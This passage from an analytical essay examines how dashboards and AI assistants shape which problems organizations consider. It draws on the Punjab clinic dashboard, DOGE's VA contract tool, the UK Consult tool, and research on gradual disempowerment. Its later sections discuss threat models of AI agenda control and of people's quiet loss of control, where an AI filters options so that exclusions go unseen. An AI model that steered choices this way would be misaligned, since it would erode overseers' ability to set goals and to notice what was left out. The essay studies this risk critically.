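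Governments often add penalties once they have a monitoring system. In August 2025 the chief minister of Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, another Pakistani province, reviewed six months of reports from its health monitoring unit. The Express Tribune's *Gandapur orders stricter checks on health system* (2025) reports that absentee doctors had been fined, officials removed and the supply of medicine improved. It would be hard to tell whether an official there now looks at attendance figures because the monitoring unit provides them or because he could be penalized.

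### Figures that nobody acts on

A dashboard can also leave priorities unchanged. Gorry and Morton thought early business systems usually did, and about one in ten of the online shop owners in Berman and Israeli's study never opened their dashboards. Government officials have another reason to ignore the figures, because someone else may stop them from acting on them.

In Punjab, 44 per cent of senior health officials said in interviews that a politician had interfered during the previous year when they tried to discipline an employee. Callen and colleagues compared clinics according to how close the last election had been in their constituency. A red row on the dashboard raised doctors' attendance by about 36 percentage points in the most competitive third, but had no apparent effect in the least competitive third. Doctors with no connection to a local politician also seemed to respond more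 than doctors who had one.

These comparisons divide 112 clinics into small groups, so they are suggestive at best, but the explanation is plausible. A politician with a safe seat can protect an absent doctor without worrying that voters will punish him for it. An official who knows the politician will block any penalty has little reason to act, even when the dashboard flags the clinic in red.

Officials' personalities may matter too. Red rows had a larger effect in districts whose senior official scored higher on a personality test covering traits such as conscientiousness. Two districts could therefore get different results from the same software because one has a more diligent senior official.

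Officials can also use figures without letting them affect a decision. Eckhouse notes that mayors, school superintendents and national politicians boast of good numbers in election campaigns. A mayor might defend the policing plan she chose last year by quoting a fall in burglaries that had no influence on her choice. Officials may even prefer not to know whether their figures are accurate. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited hospitals' reports of their own waiting times. They suggest that a suspicious observer could see this as deliberate, since proof of false figures would have spoiled the government's success.

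One way to test whether a dashboard changes officials' priorities is to ask whether they would have decided differently if it had shown something else. This is a better test than counting how often they log in or cite a figure. The Punjab dashboard makes such a test possible because it showed some clinics in red but not other, similar ones. A city could run its own test by listing its districts on a screen in random order and checking whether those at the top get more inspections or repairs.

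Studies of well-known systems probably make government dashboards look more influential than they usually are. Punjab's dashboard had a champion inside the health department and researchers who wanted it to work. CompStat included meetings that commanders had to attend. Researchers are less likely to study a dashboard that a ministry announces and then neglects, so these cases can't show how common such dashboards are.

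### England ranks its hospitals again

England returned to public rankings in September 2025, when the government published league tables of NHS trusts. The tables combine measures such as waiting times and finances into an overall score. A single rank, like a star rating, hides differences in quality among a trust's many services. Bevan and Hood pointed out that a trust with three stars, the top rating, could contain a scandalously poor service, and a trust with no stars could contain an excellent one. They also cited research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

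A trust that rises in the table may have improved its care, moved effort from unranked work or benefited from a change in how officials calculate the score. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by tracking unranked work that needs the same staff as the ranked work, such as check-ups for patients already under treatment, and by reading the minutes of trusts' board meetings. Every trust entered the tables at once, so a comparison with Welsh hospitals would again be useful.

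## What changes when the tool is an AI system?

A hospital manager who dislikes a league table can usually find out which measures go into it. The list is short and stays the same until somebody changes it. An AI assistant has no such list, and it can read any text an organization holds and write new text in response. Organizations can therefore use it in stages of a decision where dashboards play little part.

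Suppose the library gives its branch heads an AI assistant that reads every comment card, email and set of minutes. The table shows one month's decision in each of Simon's three phases, from noticing a problem to choosing a remedy.

| Phase | Dashboard | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Shows loans per branch, with arrows | Sorts 900 comments into groups that it has named, and adds that 11 of them mention a cancelled bus |
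| Designing options | Adds nothing | Drafts four proposals |
| Choosing | Shows which branch is furthest behind | Recommends one proposal and gives reasons |

The line about the bus could prompt the meeting to discuss the housing estate again. The dashboard had no row for people who can't get to a branch, but a few of them wrote in, and the assistant raised the subject without being asked. Software that reads ordinary language can pick up concerns that no form has a field for, but only from people who write to the library.

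The assistant could also have filed those 11 comments under "parking" or left them out of a one-page summary. A branch head can see that the dashboard has no figure for non-members, but she would have to read all 900 comments herself to find out what a summary omits.

The choice of the four proposals may matter even more. Nine branch heads who vote freely still can't choose the book van if it isn't one of the four. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) borrows a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. Managers can keep formal authority but lose real authority if a system drafts their options and describes the trade-offs.

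### Recommendations that a model rarely gives

Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, focuses mainly on limits set by the company that sells the model. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. An organization that buys access can write its own instructions, and its staff can word their questions as they like, but neither can undo the training. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations possible within those limits.

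Park gives the idea a simple mathematical form. Suppose a manager must choose between A and B, and a model recommends B in a share *p* of its answers when nobody steers it toward either option. Park assumes that training limits how far that share can move. He calls this limit a deviation budget and measures it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The model can reach even odds only if the budget is at least −½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)), which rises steeply as *p* approaches 1.

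| Share of answers recommending B without pressure | Smallest budget that allows even odds |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 |

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas to see how models behave in practice. In one, tests at a food company show contamination below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to keep producing and monitor the levels, and option B is to stop and find the source. He put each dilemma to each model 50 times without pressure. Then he tried three kinds of pressure to choose option A: a duty to shareholders, a threat from competitors, and a crisis in which the company would probably go bankrupt within months.

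He tested small models from OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Claude), and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training. The last column of the table counts only dilemmas in which the model initially favoured B, each tested under all three kinds of pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B | Switched to A under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
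| Llama after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

GPT and Claude never switched in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty. They differed most over the welfare of third parties, where GPT switched in seven of nine tests and Claude in one. A company's choice of model may therefore change the advice it gets about third parties, and a manager who has used only one of the models can't easily notice the difference.

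The comparison between the two Llama models is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, because the underlying model is the same, but it probably exaggerates the effect. The earlier version favoured B in half the dilemmas, and by small margins, so some of its flexibility may be noise. A model that answered at random would also look very flexible. The same training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of teaching it values.

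Park suggests that an organization could use a model's unpressured answers to predict whether it will change its recommendation under pressure. These predictions were roughly right within the aligned Llama's results but not between models. GPT chose B every time without pressure, so by the formula it should have switched less often than the aligned Llama, yet it switched almost three times as often. Its budget must be larger, but the only way to observe the budget is to apply pressure and see whether the model switches.

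He also concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem. But he applied pressure only through short, simple additions to the prompt, and a company that explained its situation at length might get further. The rigidity is also sometimes welcome. If contamination is rising, "stop and find the source" may be the best advice for a company close to bankruptcy, and its managers can still ignore it.

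In a second study, Park asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 28 per cent of the time, while the share of rankings with customers first rose from 8 to 42 per cent. So neither version was neutral. An organization that asks a model to rank competing claims without supplying its own priorities will get somebody else's, or ones the model picked up by accident from its training text.

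### "Direct patient care"

The instructions an organization gives an AI system can narrow a question much more than the vendor's training does. In February 2025, President Trump ordered US government agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. That June, the investigative news organization ProPublica reported on the AI tool that helped sort them.

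Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. The tool sent each contract to an OpenAI model, which labelled it "munchable" if the department could do without it. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

In a companion article, ProPublica analysed the instructions with experts in AI and government purchasing. The model had to judge contracts mainly by whether they directly supported patient care, but also by whether the department's own staff could do the work. Lavingia's instructions didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain which consultants were necessary, so the model had to fill in the meaning. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the connection was "multiple layers removed from direct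 clinical patient care".

The original purpose was to find waste. A reviewer looking for waste might ask what would happen at a hospital if a contract ended, and for an internet contract the answer would be obvious. The tool instead measured how far each service was from a doctor and a patient. That distance is not the same as waste, because doctors and nurses depend on a lot of work done far from the bedside.

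Some errors were cruder. The model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already held the correct figures. Waldo Jaquith, who had overseen technology contracts at the Treasury Department, said the programmers looked for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct". The model also flagged one contract despite finding no details about it. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

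A newer model could read whole contracts and would probably get the amounts right, but somebody would still have to specify what the hospitals can't do without. The red rows in Punjab came from an exact rule, so anyone who knew it could predict which clinics would turn red, whereas Lavingia's list couldn't have been predicted from his instructions because so much depended on how the model interpreted a few vague phrases.

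ProPublica also found that his only clarifications based on past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one set probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Someone who had asked which essential services the tool had wrongly flagged would have written different corrections.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes, and said that he would never recommend acting on the output without checking it and that people reviewed every contract before ending it. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff carried out several reviews. The reviewers started from a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top. It is hard to judge how freely they could disagree, because the department disclosed so little. Before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract DOGE had picked, and an internal email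 limited the defence to 255 characters, about 40 words.

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. It reports that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, but that total doesn't show how many of the cancellations the tool influenced. Officials might have cancelled some of the contracts without it.

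The department's press secretary called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said it was, as far as officials knew, the first of its kind. Lavingia also published his code, with Musk's approval. Contractors read it to learn why they might lose their business, and ProPublica's experts could examine the instructions line by line. Hardly anyone can do the same with the values a vendor has trained into a model.

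### Sorting what the public wrote

The British government has taken more care with a tool called Consult. The government runs several hundred public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, analysts read a sample, draw up a list of themes, then go through every response and note which themes it contains. Consult processes all the available responses and then suggests themes. Officials add, edit or remove themes, and a language model then matches each response to the approved list.

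The Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult to assign themes to consultation answers. Its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the tool on a consultation about disability benefits, in which reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In the main phase, they left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of answers. In an earlier phase, pairs of reviewers chose identical themes for only 65 per cent. The team also calculated an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrong themes and equals 1 when two sets match perfectly. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

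The team concluded that Consult performs at least as well as a human process, but the reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own choices, which favours the tool. Suppose two reviewers each accept 80 per cent of its answers, decide independently, and never make the same correction. They would agree with each other only when both accept Consult's answer, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Even mediocre answers would therefore match each reviewer more often than the reviewers matched each other, unless the reviewers tended to make the same corrections. Asking some reviewers to start from a blank form would be a fairer test.

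Reviewers may also have accepted some themes because they were already on the screen. They spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, although they took longer over longer ones. When they changed something, they added a theme about three times as often as they removed one, so Consult was more likely to miss a point than to invent one.

On a separate batch of answers, submitted through a campaign website, Consult's agreement with the reviewers was only 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In the second phase it was about 0.86. Such a large jump on the same kind of material suggests that the score depends heavily on how the reviewing is done.

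Accurate matching also can't capture a point that is missing from the list of themes. Reviewers could mark an answer "None of the above" if it made a substantive point that no theme covered, and they did so for 4.5 per cent of answers in the main phase, or about 3,200. The evaluation treats this as reassurance that the list missed no common theme, which is fair. The rate was almost the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents. When the team checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the order of themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, and the order of the remaining themes barely changed.

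Some rare points matter more than common ones. If 20 people out of 10,000 explain that blind applicants can't complete a new form, that is 0.2 per cent of responses, too few to appear near the top of a ranking, but one such response ought to be enough to change the form. Analysts using the old method could also miss the problem. If they drew up their themes from a sample of 300 responses, they would have a 54 per cent chance of seeing none of the 20. Consult processes every response, so it has a better chance of detecting the problem, though it may still fold it into a broad theme such as "accessibility".

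Consult keeps the original responses available behind its dashboard, so an official who suspects a gap can read them. In ordinary use, though, officials won't check every response as the evaluation's 125 reviewers did. An earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures gave somewhat weaker results, with an F1 score of 0.76 and no changes to 60 per cent of responses, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The team was still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations in September 2026 and planned a wider release in 2027.

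For its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the British innovation charity Nesta brought together 144 members of the public to discuss the tool. Two-thirds agreed that it would benefit consultations, and 85 per cent considered human oversight a necessary safeguard. Many doubted that the tool could handle slang, sarcasm or strong emotion. Nesta advised organizations to keep records of how they decided on the themes, which would let an outsider see what officials had removed.

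One participant wondered why the government was automating consultations instead of looking for other ways to learn what the public thinks. Others thought only well-informed people hear about consultations. A cheap way to analyse responses doesn't help people who don't respond, and it may make officials less inclined to replace a process that many participants considered outdated.

### More papers, closer together

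Evidence from science covers much more data, though mostly about older kinds of AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent, and agreed well with human experts on a sample.

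Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for others.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers about similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI than for other papers, and it was shorter in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields. Papers that used AI were also more clustered on a second measure, which tracked how evenly papers were spread.

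Hao and colleagues found that how much AI researchers used on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but almost unrelated to the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. This is the streetlight effect again, and they worry about questions for which data are necessarily scarce, such as how natural phenomena began.

They write in their abstract that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics that scientists study, but comparing papers that used AI with papers that didn't can't establish that. A field could gain a cluster of AI papers on data-rich problems while its scientists go on studying everything else as before. The field would narrow only if scientists dropped other topics to work on those problems, and testing that would require following individual scientists before and after they took up AI. Papers that use AI may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts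 share terms such as "neural network", even when their subjects differ.

Other results are mixed. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working separately around a popular result. But papers that cited an AI paper covered a range of topics about 3.5 per cent wider than papers that cited one without AI.

The career advantages are also hard to interpret. Ambitious scientists, or those in rich laboratories, may be quicker to try new methods. The researchers still found the advantages when they compared people with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their method also misses scientists who used AI without mentioning it. For most of the period, "AI" meant techniques for finding patterns in data that a scientist had already chosen to analyse, and these techniques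 didn't suggest what to study.

### Solved problems and new ones

Mathematicians have had to think sooner than most about how AI might affect which problems people work on. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, declared on 11 September that AI companies are harming mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. An AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to Scientific American's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett).

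The medallists don't dispute that AI can solve major problems, but they say a solution used to be a reliable sign of new understanding. People could rarely reach one without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. A company that counts solved problems as progress in mathematics is in effect surrogating, because it treats the proxy as the insight itself.

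They also argue that a student who gets the answer from a machine may never develop the judgement to pose the next problem. Years of training used to teach people to "formulate new questions and ideas" as well as to produce answers, and supervisors often choose a student's problem mainly for the skills it will build.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, begins *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) with a story about learning a good deal of mathematics from a failed attempt at a proof. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next differences are always 6. He then tried other powers and worked out the general rule for himself.

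The story can support either side. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes two centuries before, but the boy didn't know about the proof, so it did him no harm. A child who asks an AI assistant today would hear about Euler within seconds. She might stop there or ask for a harder problem that suits her.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) gives the case against the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher who wrote about value capture), argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before, with symbolic algebra and then with computer-assisted proofs. They already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, so computer-checked proofs from AI would give them more to build on. He points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that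 satellites now do it. If AI can solve the famous problems, he thinks mathematicians should be curious about what lies beyond them.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the goal but thinks they are too easy on their own profession. Universities have judged mathematicians by their lists of publications for decades. He writes that it would be strange to reward output for so long and then blame machines for being good at producing it. That seems right, and it means the metric was already influencing which problems mathematicians chose before AI arrived.

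The economist Joshua Gans draws a comparison with libraries in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026). He recalls going to the shelves for one book and finding a more interesting one beside it. People who look things up online no longer have that experience. Some libraries added a "look around" feature to replace it, but Gans has never used it, and he doesn't claim to know what readers lost.

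Michael Harris had raised a related worry in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). He wrote that publicity about AI's successes could distort the public's picture of what mathematics is for. That could affect which work attracts money and students.

Neither the declaration nor the replies include evidence about which problems mathematicians now choose, and Hao and colleagues left mathematics out of their study. One could track how many new problems people pose from AI proofs of a few famous problems, and compare that with the number posed from proofs that people wrote in earlier decades. Nguyen predicts that the AI proofs will lead to just as many new problems. The medallists fear that "mass production" of true-or-false answers will leave too few people willing to develop any of them.

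### The same suggestions for everyone

A person who reads an AI's answer first may find it hard to think of another. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that office software now often supplies the first interpretation of a document or discussion. They asked 24 professionals to judge an AI's answers to 15 reasoning questions. Seven of the answers had a planted error, a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning above it. The researchers estimate that participants accepted correct answers 71 to 81 per cent of the time and wrong ones 46 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on length.

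People did best at rejecting wrong answers of medium length, but there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so the difference could easily reflect which questions were in each group. The participants also had the question in front of them. Noticing that an assistant has answered the wrong question, or skipped a question, is probably harder than spotting a contradiction on the page.

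Other research on thinking with AI has found mixed results. Friedman and colleagues cite a review of 15 studies of people learning English, two-thirds of which reported that AI helped critical thinking and one-third that it did harm. They also cite an experiment on note-taking in which people preferred a lot of AI help but scored better on a test after a moderate amount.

These studies mostly concern how well people judge or learn, which is different from how they define a problem. An experiment on problem definition could ask people to list an organization's problems, with and without an AI's suggestions, and count both how many each person lists and how many different ones the group names. In a hypothetical example, the nine branch heads each list three problems on their own, with a little overlap, so the group names 18 different ones. With the AI's suggestions, each head lists five, but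 nearly all come from the same eight suggestions, and the group names only ten.

The library as a whole has considered fewer problems than before, even though each head has considered more. The loss could be greater across a county, where dozens of libraries may use the same model. Without it, each head's list would have reflected her own neighbourhood. A researcher who looked only at individuals would report that the assistant had widened people's thinking, and would miss the narrowing across the pooled lists.

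## Could people gradually lose the power to set agendas?

Branch heads who all get the same suggestions from an AI assistant can still throw the list away and write their own. Some researchers worry that people could lose that ability, so slowly that nobody notices it going. The worry rests on four premises:

1. Decision-support tools change what organizations treat as important.
2. Nobody deliberately chooses many of these changes.
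3. AI systems will do more and more of the noticing and problem framing that people used to do.
4. The changes add up and become hard to reverse.

If all four premises hold, people could keep the formal right to decide while losing much of their say over what they decide about. The argument needs every premise, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance.

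### How far the evidence reaches

The first premise has the best support. In Punjab, marking a row in red on a screen seems to have affected which absent doctors officials pursued, and eBay sellers ran their shops differently after getting a dashboard. Pitch-tracking data let baseball clubs ask how much a catcher's skill at receiving pitches was worth. But most of this evidence concerns which item gets attention first. There is much less evidence that a tool made people stop asking a question, partly because few studies have a record of what people asked before.

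The second premise is partly right. In nearly every case somebody chose the measure, but often they didn't choose its side effects. Pupils lost science lessons under No Child Left Behind, although their principals' stated goals hadn't changed. In the gem game, players who settled for a ruby made sensible individual choices, and no group decided to give up on diamonds.

Studies of dashboards can't test the third premise, because dashboards don't sort complaints into themes or draft proposals. The tool that labelled veterans' contracts "munchable" and the British government's Consult both do this kind of work, but these two examples aren't enough to tell how much of it organizations will eventually hand over. The premise is a forecast, though a reasonable one, since an AI system can read 900 comments in the time a person takes to read a few.

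The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Arrests in Los Angeles returned to their old level when oversight of the police eased, and the extra clinic inspections in Punjab had largely faded after a year. Major League Baseball changed its rules when it disliked how analytics had changed the game. But acres permanently replaced hides as a unit of land, and several clubs that laid off scouts may find it hard to rebuild what those scouts knew. Few studies follow an organization long enough to see whether small shifts add up. Only theory addresses whether a whole society could lose the ability to turn back, because studies of separate organizations can't show this.

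### Gradual disempowerment

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In this process, which they call gradual disempowerment, people would hand over work and decisions to AI in many small steps, most of which would make sense at the time.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a career-advice organization, breaks the argument into six claims. The first is that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well. They do so partly because people vote and spend money, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, the second reason weakens. AI systems may also win important roles because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly than people would, which could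 move economies and governments further from human interests. This drift can spread from one system to another, as when rich companies influence governments. People might eventually lose their influence permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The guide describes how this might happen at a company. A firm adopts AI and does well, so its competitors adopt it too. Years later, the board tries to change direction against its AI systems' advice, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better business strategy.

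That board can still ask whether the company should be doing something else, but competition keeps it from acting on the answer, just as it kept baseball clubs from giving up hard throwing on their own. The library's heads had the opposite problem, since they could easily have sent someone to the housing estate but didn't think of it. A public library faces little competition, so it could drop its AI assistant more easily than a bank could.

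Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives rather than measurements, and 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

### Counting who can get their way

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) tried to make such a loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. They built on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

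Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they all agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Suppose the nine branch heads decide by simple majority. Any five of them form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 such coalitions. The table shows how these figures change if AI systems replace the heads or join them.

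| Who votes | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine heads | 5 | 126 | 126 |
| Three heads | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Nine heads and four AI systems | 7 | 1,716 | 36 |
| Four heads and five AI systems | 5 | 126 | 0 |
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI could erode human agency. One is disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part, as when nine voting heads become three. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power themselves. If four AI systems join the nine heads, people still outnumber them nine to four, but only about 2 per cent of the smallest winning coalitions consist entirely of people. This figure may overstate the loss of power, because the nine heads will still win every vote if they agree.

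In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that decides everything would fit this description, but so would a human dictator or a committee of nine people that can act only unanimously, since the committee's only decisive coalition is all nine members. Tracking the danger therefore requires looking at the size and membership of coalitions as well as their number.

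In the remaining route, AI agenda control, an AI system with no vote picks the options that reach the nine heads. The first row of the table wouldn't change, because the heads would still have their 126 coalitions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls this route practically invisible: "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore." To detect it, a researcher would have to start from all the options that existed before the selection, because no coalition can choose a proposal that never reached the heads.

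Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. But when people leave most suggestions unchanged, as Consult's reviewers did, it may be because the suggestions are good or because people barely look at them.

### Whoever orders the votes

A committee of three is enough to show how strong agenda control can be, even without AI. Suppose three branch heads must choose between opening on Sundays (A), running a book van (B) and buying new stock (C).

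| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | A | B | C |
| Head 2 | B | C | A |
| Head 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. The library's director holds one vote between two of the options, then another between the winner and the remaining option.

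| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The option that enters last always wins. The director can therefore get any result she likes by choosing the order, without casting a vote or misleading anyone.

The heads could try to counter the director by voting strategically. If the first vote is between B and C, Head 2 can foresee that B would then lose to A, her last choice, so she does better to vote for C, which will beat A. But if all three heads think ahead like this, each order still leads to a different winner, so the director keeps her power and only has to pick a different order.

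She does need preferences that run in a circle. If three people ranked three options at random, that would happen only one time in 18. Otherwise, one option beats both of the others and wins in any voting order.

### Twenty options cut to three

Whoever chooses which options reach the vote has power, even when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose staff and residents send in 20 proposals, an AI assistant cuts them to three, and the nine heads vote on those.

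In the extreme case, all nine heads would rank the 20 proposals in the same order. Whoever controls the shortlist could still make any proposal win, except the bottom two, by placing it beside two that the heads like even less. The minutes would then record a unanimous vote.

Nobody has to intend this. If three of the 20 proposals were shortlisted at random, the best of them would be, on average, roughly the heads' fifth choice. An assistant with some information about their priorities should do better, and one with perfect information would always include their favourite. Heads with no time to read 20 proposals might sensibly prefer a decent shortlist to a rushed meeting, but they can't tell from three proposals whether the shortlist is good.

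A small bias could also last for years. If the assistant favours proposals with supporting figures, Sunday opening will keep making the shortlist because one branch has tried it and has figures to show. The book van will be left off, so nobody will collect the figures that could get it onto next year's list.

### Setting goals as well as reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as people's ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, whereas debates about losing control of AI usually focus on whether people can restrain the machines. By this definition, heads who carry out Sunday opening flawlessly may still have lost some control if a poor shortlist kept them from considering a goal they would have preferred. People can lose control in this sense even if no AI gains it, and the AI needn't be especially capable.

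AI can make people better at setting goals, too. Chin and colleagues give the example of a small manufacturer that can now afford to put animated instructions on its website. Institutions can use forecasting tools to spot trouble early enough to revise their plans. People can also ask an AI system to suggest goals.

Chin and colleagues worry that managers in organizations will take their goals from the system as well as their options. AI systems for management consulting typically optimize for easily measured outcomes, such as revenue growth, lower costs and market share. A company that adopts their recommendations could drift away from its own values without making a decision that was clearly wrong. Chin and colleagues think the risk is greatest for strategic goals, because a mistake can take years to show, while people can check a routine decision almost at once.

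Their evidence that this already happens is thin. They cite a firm whose engineers charge $900 an hour to help companies run AI analysts. That is evidence of demand for AI advice, but it doesn't show that any client lost sight of its aims.

They also accept that people often regain control after losing it. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, down from eleven. Klarna cut its workforce, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. This is encouraging, but customer service gives a company quick feedback because unhappy customers complain, and people are less likely to complain about a question that never came up in a strategy meeting.

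Going back also requires people who can still do the work. Chin and colleagues describe three randomized trials in which people worked with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In one test on fractions, these people solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up on more problems. Their scores might have recovered with a little practice, and solving a problem someone else has set is different from deciding which problem matters. Still, the result makes it plausible that an organization returning to its old methods could find its employees' skills weaker than it expected.

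### A week of conversations

The best data on how people defer to AI come from individuals rather than organizations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also worked on Kulveit and colleagues' paper.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or take over decisions that should reflect her values. A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so they mainly rated the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

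| What they found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to replace moral judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to take over decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

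The study found no conversation with clear signs that a user had made moral judgements at odds with her own values. Conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs were rare, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Choosing an organization's goals also depends on values, so it may carry more risk than technical work, but the study doesn't test that.

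Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. If managers respond the same way, their satisfaction with an AI assistant will be weak evidence of whether it has narrowed their choices.

The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

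The true rates could be higher or lower than the estimates. Someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so, which would make the count of actual harm too low. Another Claude model produced the ratings, and more than 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. This test is lenient because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it for all except the severe ones. Since each transcript is a single conversation, the study can't show whether a person's judgement weakens over months of use.

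### Clerks and maps did it first

Long before computers, clerks chose which letters a minister saw, and mapmakers chose which villages appeared on his map. People lived with such filters for centuries without losing control of their societies, so it is fair to ask why AI would be different.

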